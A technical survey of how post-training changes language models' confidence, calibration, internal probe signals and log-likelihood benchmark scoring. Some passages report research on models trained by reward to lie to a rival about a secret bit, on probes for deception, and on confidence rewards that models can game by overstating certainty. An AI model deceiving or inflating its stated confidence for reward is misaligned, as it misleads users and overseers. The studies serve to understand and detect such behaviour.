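Poorly calibrated probabilities can still rank answers well. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, tested this by training three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on problems from the same sources. They used supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's correct solutions for the first, RLVR for the second, and on-policy distillation for the third. In on-policy distillation, the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the stronger model's probabilities for each token.

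Their measure of confidence is how sharply the model concentrates its probability on a few next tokens. Before any reasoning, they used it to predict which problems the model would solve. The table reports this as AUROC, the chance that a solved problem had a higher confidence than an unsolved one, where 0.5 is guessing. After the reasoning, they compared a majority vote among all the sampled solutions with a vote among only the most confident 10%. The figures are averages over four mathematics tests:

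| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions | Accuracy, most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| RLVR | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After RLVR, the model's confidence before reasoning tended to be higher on problems it went on to fail. This may be because the first token of a solution is often a stock opening that has little to do with the answer. But once the model had written a full solution, its token probabilities were the most useful of the four for choosing between solutions. In the later part of its reasoning, the distilled model became more confident on wrong solutions than on right ones.

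Two of the four tests contain only 30 problems each, and all the results come from one starting model. The results are still evidence against the view that training on correctness simply destroys the information in token probabilities. Li, Du and colleagues did not measure whether answers with a confidence of 0.7 are right 70% of the time, so a model could do well in this comparison and still have a large expected calibration error (ECE).

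Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, found that models tuned with RLHF were worse than their base models at predicting the next token in arbitrary documents. They suggest that a model has to limit its randomness to write a long, coherent answer. In their experiments, tuned models concentrated probability on phrases that recurred across many answers to the same prompt. These phrases work as an outline for the rest of the answer, but favoring them makes the model worse at predicting documents that don't contain them.

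### Is the overconfidence a category error?

Wagner and Abend argue that much of this research misreads token probabilities. In their example of a coin biased toward heads, a text predictor's probability for "heads" should match how often writers mention it, while a system that has to guess the next toss should say "heads" every time. Only a system asked for the chance of heads should report the coin's bias. They call it a "category error" to treat the guesser's probability of 1 for "heads" as its degree of belief that the coin will land heads.

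The same reasoning applies to factual questions. Suppose two models give the same birth date for someone, but one adds that the date is uncertain. If neither has a better answer, both should give that date every time, so its probability can't show which model is less confident. Wagner and Abend regard the overconfidence that other researchers report as evidence for their account, because a model that always gives its best answer will have token probabilities above its accuracy.

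More precisely, their account predicts that a model that always gave its best guess with a probability of 1 would have an ECE of 1 minus its accuracy. For Gemma 3 4B in the chat format, this would be 0.42, which matches the measured error. The predicted and measured errors are 0.26 and 0.25 for Gemma 3 27B, but 0.31 and 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B. Assuming the published errors refer to the chosen answer, the Gemma models behave almost exactly like Wagner and Abend's ideal responder, while the Llama models still spread their probability over several options. On this view the Llama models have the defect, because a user who samples their answers will sometimes get one with a lower probability than the model's best guess.

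If Wagner and Abend are right, a high ECE for a chat model's token probabilities is not a failure, and what does count as one depends on what the model was asked to do. A model asked to continue a document fails if its probabilities don't match the text that usually follows. Li, Shi and colleagues' results are evidence of this failure, although a developer could reply that nobody uses a chat model for that task. A model asked a question fails if it could have given an answer that was more likely to be right. A model asked for a probability fails if the events it calls 70% likely don't happen about 70% of the time.

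The argument works less well for base models. Wagner and Abend expect a prompt made of questions and answers to make the model guess instead of predicting text, and so to concentrate its probability on the best guess. Yet Nakkiran and colleagues used such prompts, and the base models' answer frequencies matched their accuracy. This makes sense if the example answers are all correct, because the most likely text after the next question is then its correct answer, and a predictor that doesn't know the answer should divide its probability according to how likely each candidate is to be correct. Wagner and Abend accept that token probabilities match event probabilities when the text consists of faithful reports, and a list of correctly answered questions comes close to that. Base models' token probabilities can therefore serve as credences for some questions, though not for the coin.

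Overconfidence is also weaker evidence for their account than they suggest, because it has other causes. For example, the normalisation in GRPO made models overconfident even when the reward favoured honest probabilities.

Tuned probabilities can also contain usable information about correctness, since adjusting a single temperature repaired the calibration of Anthropic's model. Wagner and Abend allow for a separately trained probability estimator, and a temperature fitted to answers marked right or wrong is a very simple one. Their argument is strongest against reading a tuned model's raw probability as a credence, but it doesn't show that the probability is useless as evidence.

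### Why stated confidence needs its own reward

Wagner and Abend argue that the problem does not apply to stated probabilities. When someone asks for a probability, they say, the accurate answer is the one you believe, so even a system that optimizes only for accuracy has no reason to exaggerate. They admit that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, but attribute this to "the model's reasoning or knowledge, not [...] the objective".

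But training also rewards the probability a model states, and a grader can normally check only whether the answer was right, not what probability the model should have reported. The scoring rule determines whether an honest report gets the best average score. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right and reports a confidence $s$. If its reward is $s$ when right and $1-s$ when wrong, an honest report of 0.7 gets 0.58 on average, while a report of 1 gets 0.70. If its penalty is instead the squared difference between its report and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), the average penalty is 0.21 for the honest report and 0.30 for a report of 1. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper when the honest report gets the best average score. Under the reward models that Leng and colleagues tested, high stated confidence scored best regardless of the answer, so the objective was at least partly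 at fault.

Token probabilities can also express confidence in principle. The log-probability reward in the previous section makes it optimal for them to match the model's actual confidence, but the model then has to spread its answers and is less accurate when a user samples them. A stated probability avoids this loss of accuracy, because a model that predicts a coin with a 60% chance of heads can answer "heads" every time and still report 60%. This is a better argument for stated confidence than the claim that a system has no reason to exaggerate when asked for a probability.

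Leng and colleagues tried two ways to fix the reward. In one, they trained the reward model to prefer high confidence on the better response in each training pair and low confidence on the worse one. Compared with ordinary PPO, this lowered Llama 3 8B's ECE on GSM8K by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7. In the other, they kept the reward model but removed the confidence score from the response before scoring it. If $\hat r$ is the resulting score, $\Delta$ is a running average of past scores and $s$ is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, the policy receives

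$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\Delta)(s-0.5)$$

This removes the automatic advantage of sounding confident, and it lowered the calibration error. But the reward is linear in $s$, so it isn't a proper scoring rule. If the model expects its answer to score 0.2 above the average, a confidence of 0.7 adds 0.08 to the reward and a confidence of 1 adds 0.20. The model's best policy is to report complete confidence in every answer it expects to score above average and zero confidence in the others. With enough training and a weak enough KL penalty, the stated confidence would therefore show only whether the model expected an above-average score.

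## Whether internal uncertainty changes or only the output

A tuned model's probabilities are often too high, but this doesn't show where in the network the error arises. Suppose a base model gives an answer a probability of 0.6 and the tuned version gives it 0.92. Tuning may have changed the network's internal estimate, so that nothing inside the tuned model still corresponds to 0.6. Or it may have left the estimate alone and changed how the later layers turn it into output. The measurements for simple facts suggest that tuning changes only the output. There is much less evidence about whether the same holds for degrees of uncertainty after reinforcement learning.

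### What each hypothesis predicts

If tuning rewrote the estimate, no method of reading the tuned network's internal states should recover the 0.6, including one fitted to the base model. If tuning changed only the output, methods fitted to either model should recover it from the tuned network. The estimate could also survive in a different form, in which case a method fitted to the tuned model would work but one fitted to the base model would not.

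Recalibration is a weaker test. If tuning only stretches the log-odds by a constant factor, a single temperature will undo it, as one nearly did for Anthropic's RLHF model. But a temperature would work equally well if the stretching happened in an early layer and every later layer used the exaggerated estimate. A temperature can also fail when the internal estimate is intact, because an output that gives every best guess a probability near 1 has lost differences in confidence that may remain inside the model.

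The theory allows fine-tuning to change the network's internal uncertainty or only its output. Without a KL penalty, the best policy is the same whether its best guess has a 51% or a 99% chance of being right, so training does not favor recording or erasing this difference inside the network.

### Probes, patching and entropy neurons

Most language models are stacks of layers. At each position in the text, every layer adds its output to a vector called the residual stream. The final value of this vector is the hidden representation, which the output matrix turns into logits. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes the vector at one layer as input. To train one, researchers freeze the model, record the vector $h$ for many labelled examples, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$ predicts the label, such as whether a statement is true. The weights define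 a direction, and the probe's score rises as $h$ moves along it.

A probe shows that information is present in the hidden state, but not that it affects the output. To test for an effect, a researcher can use activation patching, which means running the model on two texts, copying the hidden state at one layer and token from one run into the other, and measuring how the output changes. In a related method, steering, the researcher adds a direction to the hidden state while the model runs.

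*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes "entropy neurons" in the last layer that act much like a temperature setting. They write mostly in directions that the output matrix maps to almost zero, so they hardly favour any particular token. But LayerNorm rescales the whole vector to a fixed size just before the output matrix is applied. If the part in those directions grows, the rest has to shrink, and so do all the logits. For example, suppose the part that affects the logits has length 3 and the part that doesn't has length zero. Increasing the second part to length 4 makes the total length 5, and scaling it back to 3 multiplies every logit by 0.6. A gap of 2 between the top two tokens falls to 1.2, which lowers the top token's probability from 0.88 to 0.77 if the others are negligible. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that switching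 off the three strongest such neurons in GPT-2 Medium changed the spread of the probabilities but had little effect on which tokens the model predicted.

Entropy neurons are therefore an obvious place for tuning to change a model's confidence without changing its estimates.

### Facts, truth and refusal before and after tuning

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models with their supervised fine-tuned and final instruction-tuned versions, mainly in the Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B families. They patched hidden states from true statements into false ones, such as from "The city of Paris is in France" into "The city of Seattle is in France", and mapped the layers and tokens where this moved the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". For Llama, the base and tuned models' maps correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets.

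States patched from the base model into the tuned model almost always worked, but states patched the other way often failed. Tuning seems to have kept the old representations of facts usable while adding new ones that the base model can't use.

To find a "truthfulness direction", Du and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones. They found a "refusal direction" in the same way from harmful and harmless requests. The table shows how well each direction worked in the instruction-tuned Llama model, depending on which model it came from:

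| Test in the tuned model | Tuned model's own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities classified correctly | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Statements about inventors classified correctly | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Harmless requests refused after adding the refusal direction | 100% | 8% |
| Harmful requests refused after removing the refusal direction | 1% | 95% |

The truthfulness direction transferred with almost no loss, and steering with it gave the same result. The refusal direction didn't transfer, so it serves as a control showing that the test can detect a change when tuning has built something new.

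The truth results are good evidence against wholesale rewriting, but they concern clear-cut statements. A direction could still separate obvious truths from obvious falsehoods after the difference between 60% and 90% confidence had disappeared. The prompts also contained four worked examples so that the model's next word would be "TRUE" or "FALSE". The researchers took the direction from the last token before that word, so it may partly encode which word the model is about to write.

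Du and colleagues selected ten entropy neurons in each model and found that the base and tuned versions largely shared them, with very similar weights. They concluded that these neurons can't account for the difference in confidence. But a neuron with unchanged weights can still have a different effect if the tuned model activates it less, so comparing weights doesn't completely rule them out.

### Changes in the late layers

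Other studies find that models adjust their confidence late in the network. *Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) applied the output matrix to the hidden state after every layer, as if the network ended there. On humanities questions from MMLU, the small model Phi-2 was near chance until layer 22 and reached its full accuracy by layer 26. Its calibration error rose until layer 28 and then fell over the last few layers, while its accuracy barely changed. Tuning could therefore make a model overconfident by disrupting only these final layers. However, the calibration errors measured at earlier layers are rough, because training never fitted the output matrix to those layers.

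Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for separate signals for accuracy and stated confidence. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, one probe's score correlated at 0.80 with how often the model solved a problem in 50 attempts. A second probe predicted the model's stated confidence. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles, so moving along one barely changes the other probe's score.

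Miao and Ungar then took the stated-confidence direction from base models and used it to steer the instruction-tuned versions. In Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered the average stated confidence from 88% to 11% or raised it to 96%, depending on the steering. They conclude that tuned models are probably overconfident because they fail to read out a signal they still have. The transfer test supports only part of this conclusion. It used the direction for stated confidence, not the one for accuracy, so it shows that tuning preserved a way to control the output but doesn't show whether the internal estimate of accuracy survived.

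Experiments in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) suggest that Gemma 3 27B stores an assessment at the line break just after the answer and retrieves it at the colon just before the confidence score. Patching and steering were most effective at these two positions, though the results also allow for other pathways.

The most direct evidence that training can act on the readout comes from Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*. They used GRPO to train a model to state its confidence $s$, with a reward of $2s-s^2$ for a right answer and $-s^2$ for a wrong one. This is the usual correctness reward minus the squared error of the stated confidence, so it favours honest reports. Calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%.

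In a separate comparison, Guo and colleagues tested whether rescaling the original confidences would have been enough:

| Method | Calibration error | Wrong answers with confidence above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.357 | 88.5% |
| Single temperature | 0.185 | 69.4% |
| Training on the confidence reward | 0.036 | 3.2% |

Temperature scaling can't change which answers get higher confidence, so the extra improvement suggests that training drew on information missing from the original stated confidence. The model's output probabilities changed almost entirely at the digits of the confidence score, and the measured similarity between hidden states before and after training stayed close to its maximum of 1. Both results fit a change in the readout, but the similarity measure compares overall geometry and could miss a change in a few directions. Guo and colleagues call their patching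 results "suggestive rather than definitive".

When they instead trained the model to write an uncertainty marker midway through its reasoning, the late layers changed considerably. Both experiments trained the model to report uncertainty, so the results show how training can repair confidence, which may differ from how ordinary tuning damages it.

### Signals that predict correctness

If a reasoning model retains an internal estimate of its uncertainty, a probe should be able to predict whether its answers are right. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split chains of thought wherever the model reached an intermediate answer, and trained probes to predict whether that answer was correct. The probes' calibration error was 0.10 or lower in 21 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, and in many cases a linear probe was enough. Some of the information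 about correctness was present before the model had written the answer.

A low calibration error is less impressive for a probe than for a model, because the probe learns from labels how often answers are right. The probe's ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones is more informative, and it transferred poorly between subjects. For a Llama-based model, a probe trained on school mathematics had a 0.82 chance of scoring a correct answer above an incorrect one (its AUROC) on new problems of that kind, but only a 0.56 chance on logic puzzles.

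The probe did worse on an ordinary instruction-tuned Llama model than on the version trained to reason at length, so training seems to have strengthened the signal in this case. But of the six reasoning models, only QwQ-32B was trained with reinforcement learning. The others were trained by supervised fine-tuning on solutions from DeepSeek-R1.

Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, found another gap between internal states and output in OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. For rare facts that appeared in that data, probes separated the relevant hidden states with 84% accuracy, while the models expressed the facts only 54% of the time. The gap narrowed in larger models. These measures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a model may have the information even when it answers wrongly.

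Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked explicitly for expected reward in the model's hidden state. They defined the value of a partial solution as the probability that the model would go on to reach a correct answer, and trained a probe to predict it. Fewer than 1% of the numbers in the hidden state were enough, and they call these "value neurons". They also found "dopamine neurons", which track how much a new paragraph raises or lowers the chance of success.

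Qwen2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, a model trained by RLVR, scored 75.2% on a mathematics test. Setting the value neurons of one layer to zero reduced its accuracy to 20.3%, averaged over four choices of layer, compared with 74.6% when random neurons were set to zero. For one of these layers, setting the value neurons to zero had little effect on two tests of factual recall.

Xu and colleagues motivate their search with the soft Bellman equations, which don't require a network to have neurons that represent the value $V(s)$. The value cancels in the softmax, so a network could produce the optimal probabilities without computing it. The removal experiment shows that the model needs the selected neurons to reason, but they could carry something other than the value that reasoning depends on. Xu and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary and mention that these neurons may just be ones with unusually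 large activations.

### Objections to the probe evidence

A probe trained on correct labels may learn to solve the task itself. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) tests this with addition problems. Probes could predict the first digit of the true sum even when the model gave a wrong one. If the probes had been doing the addition, they should have succeeded in any layer where the two numbers were readable. But they were accurate only in deeper layers, which suggests that the model had computed the sum.

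*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes avoiding labels by training the model on random rewards, so that no improvement can come from correct answers leaking into the reward. This tests which abilities training can bring out, but it doesn't measure the model's estimate for a particular question.

A probe may also detect the format of a text. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained probes that distinguished three types of reasoning in Qwen3-14B with 100% accuracy. After they removed the linear effects of the source dataset, the number of options and the response length, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance. But each type of reasoning came from a single dataset, so removing the effect of the dataset would also remove the information about reasoning type. The experiment therefore shows that the probes' initial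 accuracy wasn't evidence that they detected reasoning, but it doesn't show that format fully explains that accuracy.

The objection also holds for probes of correctness. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, compared a probe with a classifier that used only eleven features of the written solution, such as sentence length and signs of backtracking. The probe's AUROC was 0.81, against 0.77 to 0.78 for the classifier. A different probe of the same hidden states reversed the ranking of two kinds of failed solution. Researchers can therefore get different "estimates" from the same hidden state, depending partly on how they train the probe.

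Even a real signal may have no effect on what the model does. When Zhang and colleagues stopped a model's reasoning as soon as the probe's confidence was high, they cut token use by up to 24% without losing accuracy. Evidently, the point at which the model stopped on its own did not fully reflect that information.

Few studies isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Du and colleagues' finished models combine several stages of tuning, and Xu and colleagues compared the positions of value neurons in two RLVR models with each other. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) compares a supervised model with later checkpoints from reinforcement learning. It reports that the spread of the model's first-token probabilities falls steadily, but this measures only the output.

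Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, cites one study that probed the internals of four models for deception after RLVR. The probes' average AUROC on unfamiliar subjects fell to 0.376. A score below 0.5 means that the ranking is partly reversed, which can happen while the information is still there, so the drop doesn't by itself show that training destroyed the signal.

### Truth or expected reward

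When a reliable grader rewards correct answers, the probability that an answer is true equals its expected reward. Every example then has the same label for both, so training a probe on such examples cannot show which of the two it detects. Xu and colleagues' value neurons could therefore encode expected reward, confidence in the answer, or both.

Jayabahu separated truth from reward in a simple game. The prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model earns a reward for reporting it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Gemma 2 9B learned to lie perfectly to rivals. A probe trained on conversations with allies to predict the true bit had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so it ranked them almost perfectly by the rewarded answer, which has the higher Q-value. The model was also about to give that answer, so the probe may have detected the coming output.

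A probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000, so reward training had not erased the truth from the hidden states. But adding the probe's direction to the hidden states made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, so there was little sign that the model used that direction. The bit also appears in the prompt, so the probe may have detected a copy of it. A probe succeeded in a harder version too, where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. But Jayabahu had instructed that model to deceive, because three attempts to train the behaviour by reward had failed.

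Probes may also be detecting the model's own judgement. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected cases where a model confidently endorsed a wrong answer or rejected a right one. Probes trained on correctness often ranked the wrong, endorsed answers higher. This is a defect in a truth detector, but it is useful for finding credences, which can be mistaken. However, tuning may also have rewarded the model for endorsing certain answers.

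A more decisive test would train two copies of one model by RLVR, using graders that disagree only on one recognisable subject, such as chemistry. One grader always gives the correct verdict, while the other reverses its verdict on chemistry answers 80% of the time. For a written chemistry answer with a 90% chance of being true, the expected reward is 0.90 under the first grader and $0.9\times0.2+0.1\times0.8=0.26$ under the second. Researchers would fit a probe before this training, then apply it unchanged to the same written answers in both copies. The probe should give about 0.90 in both copies if it tracks truth, but drop to about 0.26 in the second if it tracks expected reward.

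They would also need to fit new probes to each copy, using both subjects on which truth and reward agree and subjects on which they disagree. Jayabahu shows why new and carried-over probes are both necessary. In a Llama model whose weights never changed, a refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 under one prompt, while a probe carried over from another prompt had an AUROC of 0.986.

A lower score in the second copy could also mean that the dishonest grader had changed the model's beliefs about chemistry. To check this, the researchers could ask the model ungraded practical questions that depend on the same facts, such as which substances are safe to mix. If those answers stayed correct while the probe's score fell, the direction would be tracking reward. If they also became wrong, tuning would probably have changed the model's beliefs.

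## Multiple-choice scoring of chat models by log-likelihood

Many benchmarks compute the log-probability of each listed answer and count the most probable one as the model's choice, without having the model write anything. In a base model, this choice is a prediction of text, but tuning makes it also depend on what training rewarded. A benchmark can therefore mark a tuned model wrong because tuning made the wording of the true answer less likely.

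### How the scoring works

The software builds a prompt from the question, sometimes with a few solved examples. In the cloze format, the prompt doesn't list the options. The software appends the full text of each option separately and adds up the log-probabilities of that option's tokens. In the other common format, the prompt lists the options with letters, and the software compares the probabilities of the letters. *PalmX 2025* (2025), a competition on Arabic and Islamic culture, scores letters so that the length of an option doesn't affect the result.

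Length matters in the cloze format because every extra token lowers the summed log-probability. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* explains that the LM Evaluation Harness, a common testing program, reports accuracy based on the plain sum as "acc" and accuracy based on the sum divided by the option's length in bytes as "acc_norm". Other researchers divide by the number of tokens. Suppose a three-token option has a log-probability of −3 and an eight-token option has −4.8. The short option has the higher sum, but the long option has the higher average per token (−0.6 against −1.0). *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* finds that dividing by length often overcorrects and creates a bias toward long answers.

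*TruthfulQA* (2021), a benchmark of common misconceptions, has two log-likelihood scores, which *No One Size Fits All* (2026) defines. MC1 is the share of questions on which the single true option has the highest log-probability. MC2 applies to questions with several true and false answers, and is the share of the answers' total probability assigned to the true ones. Stanford AIMS's *TruthfulQA-MC* preserves MC1 results for 150 models from the evaluation records of the first Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. Scoring details can matter a lot. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* found that different implementations of MMLU gave very different scores and even changed the order of the models.

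Scoring by log-likelihood made sense for early base models because, as *Look at the Text* (2024) explains, they followed instructions too poorly to give readable answers. Current practice varies. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of common sense in over 100 languages, uses log-probabilities for base models and written answers for tuned ones. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) grades written answers from all its models, partly because several commercial developers don't provide log-probabilities. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) uses log-likelihood for open-weight models and written answers for closed ones, so score differences between the two groups may partly reflect the scoring method. *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, by the creators of TruthfulQA, reports that many people now run that benchmark by showing the model all the options and asking it to pick one.

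### How a trained preference can reverse the order

If a tuned model follows the optimal policy, the gap between its log-probabilities for a true option and a false one is the reference model's gap plus $1/\beta$ times the difference in their rewards. If the reward favours the false option strongly enough, for example because of its tone, length or caution, the tuned model gives that option the higher log-probability even when the reference model favoured the true one.

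The following example is constructed, not measured. A benchmark asks whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and lists a blunt true answer and a careful false one. The model could also write a careful true answer, which isn't on the list. The grader rewards only careful wording, and $\beta=0.5$:

| Answer | On the list? | Reference probability | Reward | Tuned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
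| "No." (true) | Yes | 0.50 | 0 | 0.12 |
| "It may raise the risk for some people." (false) | Yes | 0.15 | 1 | 0.26 |
| "There is no good evidence that it does." (true) | No | 0.35 | 1 | 0.62 |

Unlike the reference model, the tuned model ranks the false option above the true one, so the benchmark marks it wrong. But when a user asks the question without listing options, the tuned model gives a true answer 74% of the time.

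The order reverses whenever the false option's reward exceeds the true option's by more than $0.5\log(0.50/0.15)=0.60$. A grader that added 0.3 for a true answer would still reverse it, because careful wording would leave the false option's reward 0.7 higher.

If tuning a model to refuse lowers every option's probability by the same proportion, their ranking stays the same. But if only the true option contains something the model has learned to avoid, such as the dose of a dangerous drug, that option may rank below a harmless false one.

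A preference can also raise a model's score. In the first version of *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (2026), words such as "may" appeared only in correct options and "always" only in wrong ones. The correct option was also the longest in more than 55% of questions, compared with 25% expected by chance. A model tuned to prefer long, hedged answers would have done better on this test without knowing any more geology. Lengthening 136 wrong options later reduced the figure to 43%.

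### Errors that also affect base models

The unlisted answer in the example takes probability from a listed answer with the same meaning. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in GPT-2 and GPT-3, so it doesn't require tuning. In one example, a question asks what someone should use to submerge himself in water. The correct option is "whirlpool bath", but a model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't listed, and so rank "puddle" above the correct option. A low probability therefore doesn't mean the model treats an answer as false. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with the phrase "A computer is not an". A small base model gave "airplane", a valid continuation, a probability of only 0.0055 because dozens of other words were also plausible.

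Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when this competition can't affect the result. If the top two options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, only 0.10 remains for all other text. Adding all of it to the second option would raise that option to only 0.45. In the knuckle example, 0.62 lies outside the list and the gap between the options is only 0.14, so competition could have changed the order. Listing the options in the prompt usually moves most of the probability onto them. When the prompt also included two solved examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the instruction-tuned models' predictions.

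Scoring letters avoids competition between wordings, but models may favour a particular letter or position. Text frequency could give a base model such a bias, since "A" is probably a more common token than "D". *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) reports that removing the letters clearly reduced the bias, while shuffling them among the options hardly changed it, which suggests that the letters are a main cause. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) finds the results of shuffling too variable to support this conclusion, and reports that models given rare symbols in place of letters favoured some of the symbols. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), some models avoided option D, but the average score over all four positions of the correct answer was very close to the original score, so the original order had caused little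 error. Averaging over positions is still a sensible precaution.

### Errors that tuning adds

A tuned model often starts its answer with a word such as "Sure", or declines to answer. The probabilities of the letters as first tokens may then be poor predictors of its written answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the most probable letter with the written answer for six tuned models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. On MMLU, the two disagreed on 51% of questions for Llama 2 7B, 13% for Llama 2 70B and between 9% and 15% for the Mistral models. Llama 2 7B answered 41.0% of the questions correctly in writing, but first-token scoring gave it only 34.9%. On survey questions about public issues, its disagreement rate reached 66%, and refusals caused much of it.

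Asking the models to start with a letter usually reduced the disagreement between first-token scoring and written answers but didn't eliminate it. An example in the prompt could make it worse. When the example ended in "Answer: C", first-token scoring selected C for Llama 2 70B about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly. For five of the six models, written answers also changed less than first-token answers when the researchers shuffled the options.

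These are old models, and the larger ones were already more consistent. But first-token probabilities can still be poor indicators of correctness in newer models. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports an experiment in which Gemma 4 31B had to start its solutions to school mathematics problems with each of its 20 most probable first tokens. Tuning made the probabilities much more concentrated but no more informative about success. The tuned version gave the most probable token a probability of 0.995 and the twentieth about 0.0000003, yet it solved nearly as many problems when it started with the twentieth. The base model spread its probability more widely, and its accuracy fell from 70% with the first token to 55% with the twentieth.

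Scoring whole options also gives lower results than grading written answers. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, compared the two for 36 instruction-tuned models. The table gives average accuracy in %:

| Benchmark | Log-likelihood | Written, answer only | Written, reasoning allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39.9 | 59.4 | 62.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 46.3 | 74.4 | 76.2 |
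| TruthfulQA | 33.2 | 51.3 | 51.6 |

Reasoning explains little of the gap, because the models did almost as well when asked for the answer alone. But the comparison includes no base models, so it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from tuning, or how much of tuning's share comes from a preference about style.

Likelihood can also improve while written answers get worse. In *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility* (2026), supervised fine-tuning of a medical image model made the correct answers to its training questions far more probable. But the share of its written answers that matched them exactly fell from 57% to 2%, mainly because the model wrote a list and didn't stop. The first item on the list was correct 72% of the time. Log-likelihood was arguably the better measure of what this model had learned, but it didn't reflect the failure to stop, which would make the model almost unusable.

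Evidence from options with similar wording suggests that tuning does little to change how models rank facts. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) turned each option into a statement, usually with the same sentence structure as its rivals, and tested which statement each of 95 models gave the highest probability. Base and tuned models were about equally accurate on this test, although tuning greatly improved their answers to prompts. This fits the idea that tuning mostly affects how a model answers, since options with the same form differ little in style. But the researchers presented the statements without the question or the chat format, so preferences about how an assistant should reply may not have applied. Two models can also be equally accurate while ranking different statements correctly.

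### Which remedies remove preference

**Grading written answers** removes the penalty for using an unlisted wording, and in the constructed example it would correctly credit the tuned model with a true answer 74% of the time. However, it requires a reliable grader. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that a program looking for a fixed answer format moved Qwen3 32B down 18 places in a ranking of 36 models. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) instead used a second model to compare each free answer with a reference answer. On hard mathematics problems, a matcher with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 for agreement with a rule-based check, where 1 is perfect agreement, while multiple choice scored 0.26. Leaving out the options also prevents a model from using them to guess the answer. Chandak and colleagues trained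 a model to choose among the options without seeing the question, and it picked the true one in 83% of questions from the newest version of TruthfulQA.

Written answers still reflect trained preferences about content. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so its written score there was zero. That score fairly measures what a user would get, but not the model's credences.

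To compensate for rare wordings, Holtzman and colleagues subtract a baseline from each option's log-probability after the question. The baseline is the option's log-probability after a content-free prompt, such as "the answer is:". For the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 61.0% to 66.7% but lowered it on an easy science test from 73.5% to 63.3%. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that subtracting the baseline generally reduced accuracy for models that benefited from seeing the options, as instruction-tuned models often do.

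In theory, the subtraction can also remove some trained preferences. If tuning favours careful wording equally after both prompts, it adds the same amount to both log-probabilities, and their difference doesn't change. But a preference for caution only on medical questions wouldn't affect the baseline, so it would remain in the score. Dividing by length, or writing options of equal length as in *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), corrects only for an effect of wording, not for trained preferences.

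**Comparing with the reference model.** Scoring the reference model alone removes everything that tuning added, including any new knowledge. The log-ratio cancels wording effects that the two models share and keeps the preference that tuning added. In the constructed example, the implicit reward is −0.72 for the blunt true answer and 0.28 for both careful answers, only one of which is true. The two true answers differ by 1 and the two careful answers do not differ, so tuning rewarded careful wording and not truth. A researcher could run this test on a real model by writing every true and false option in both a blunt and a careful form.

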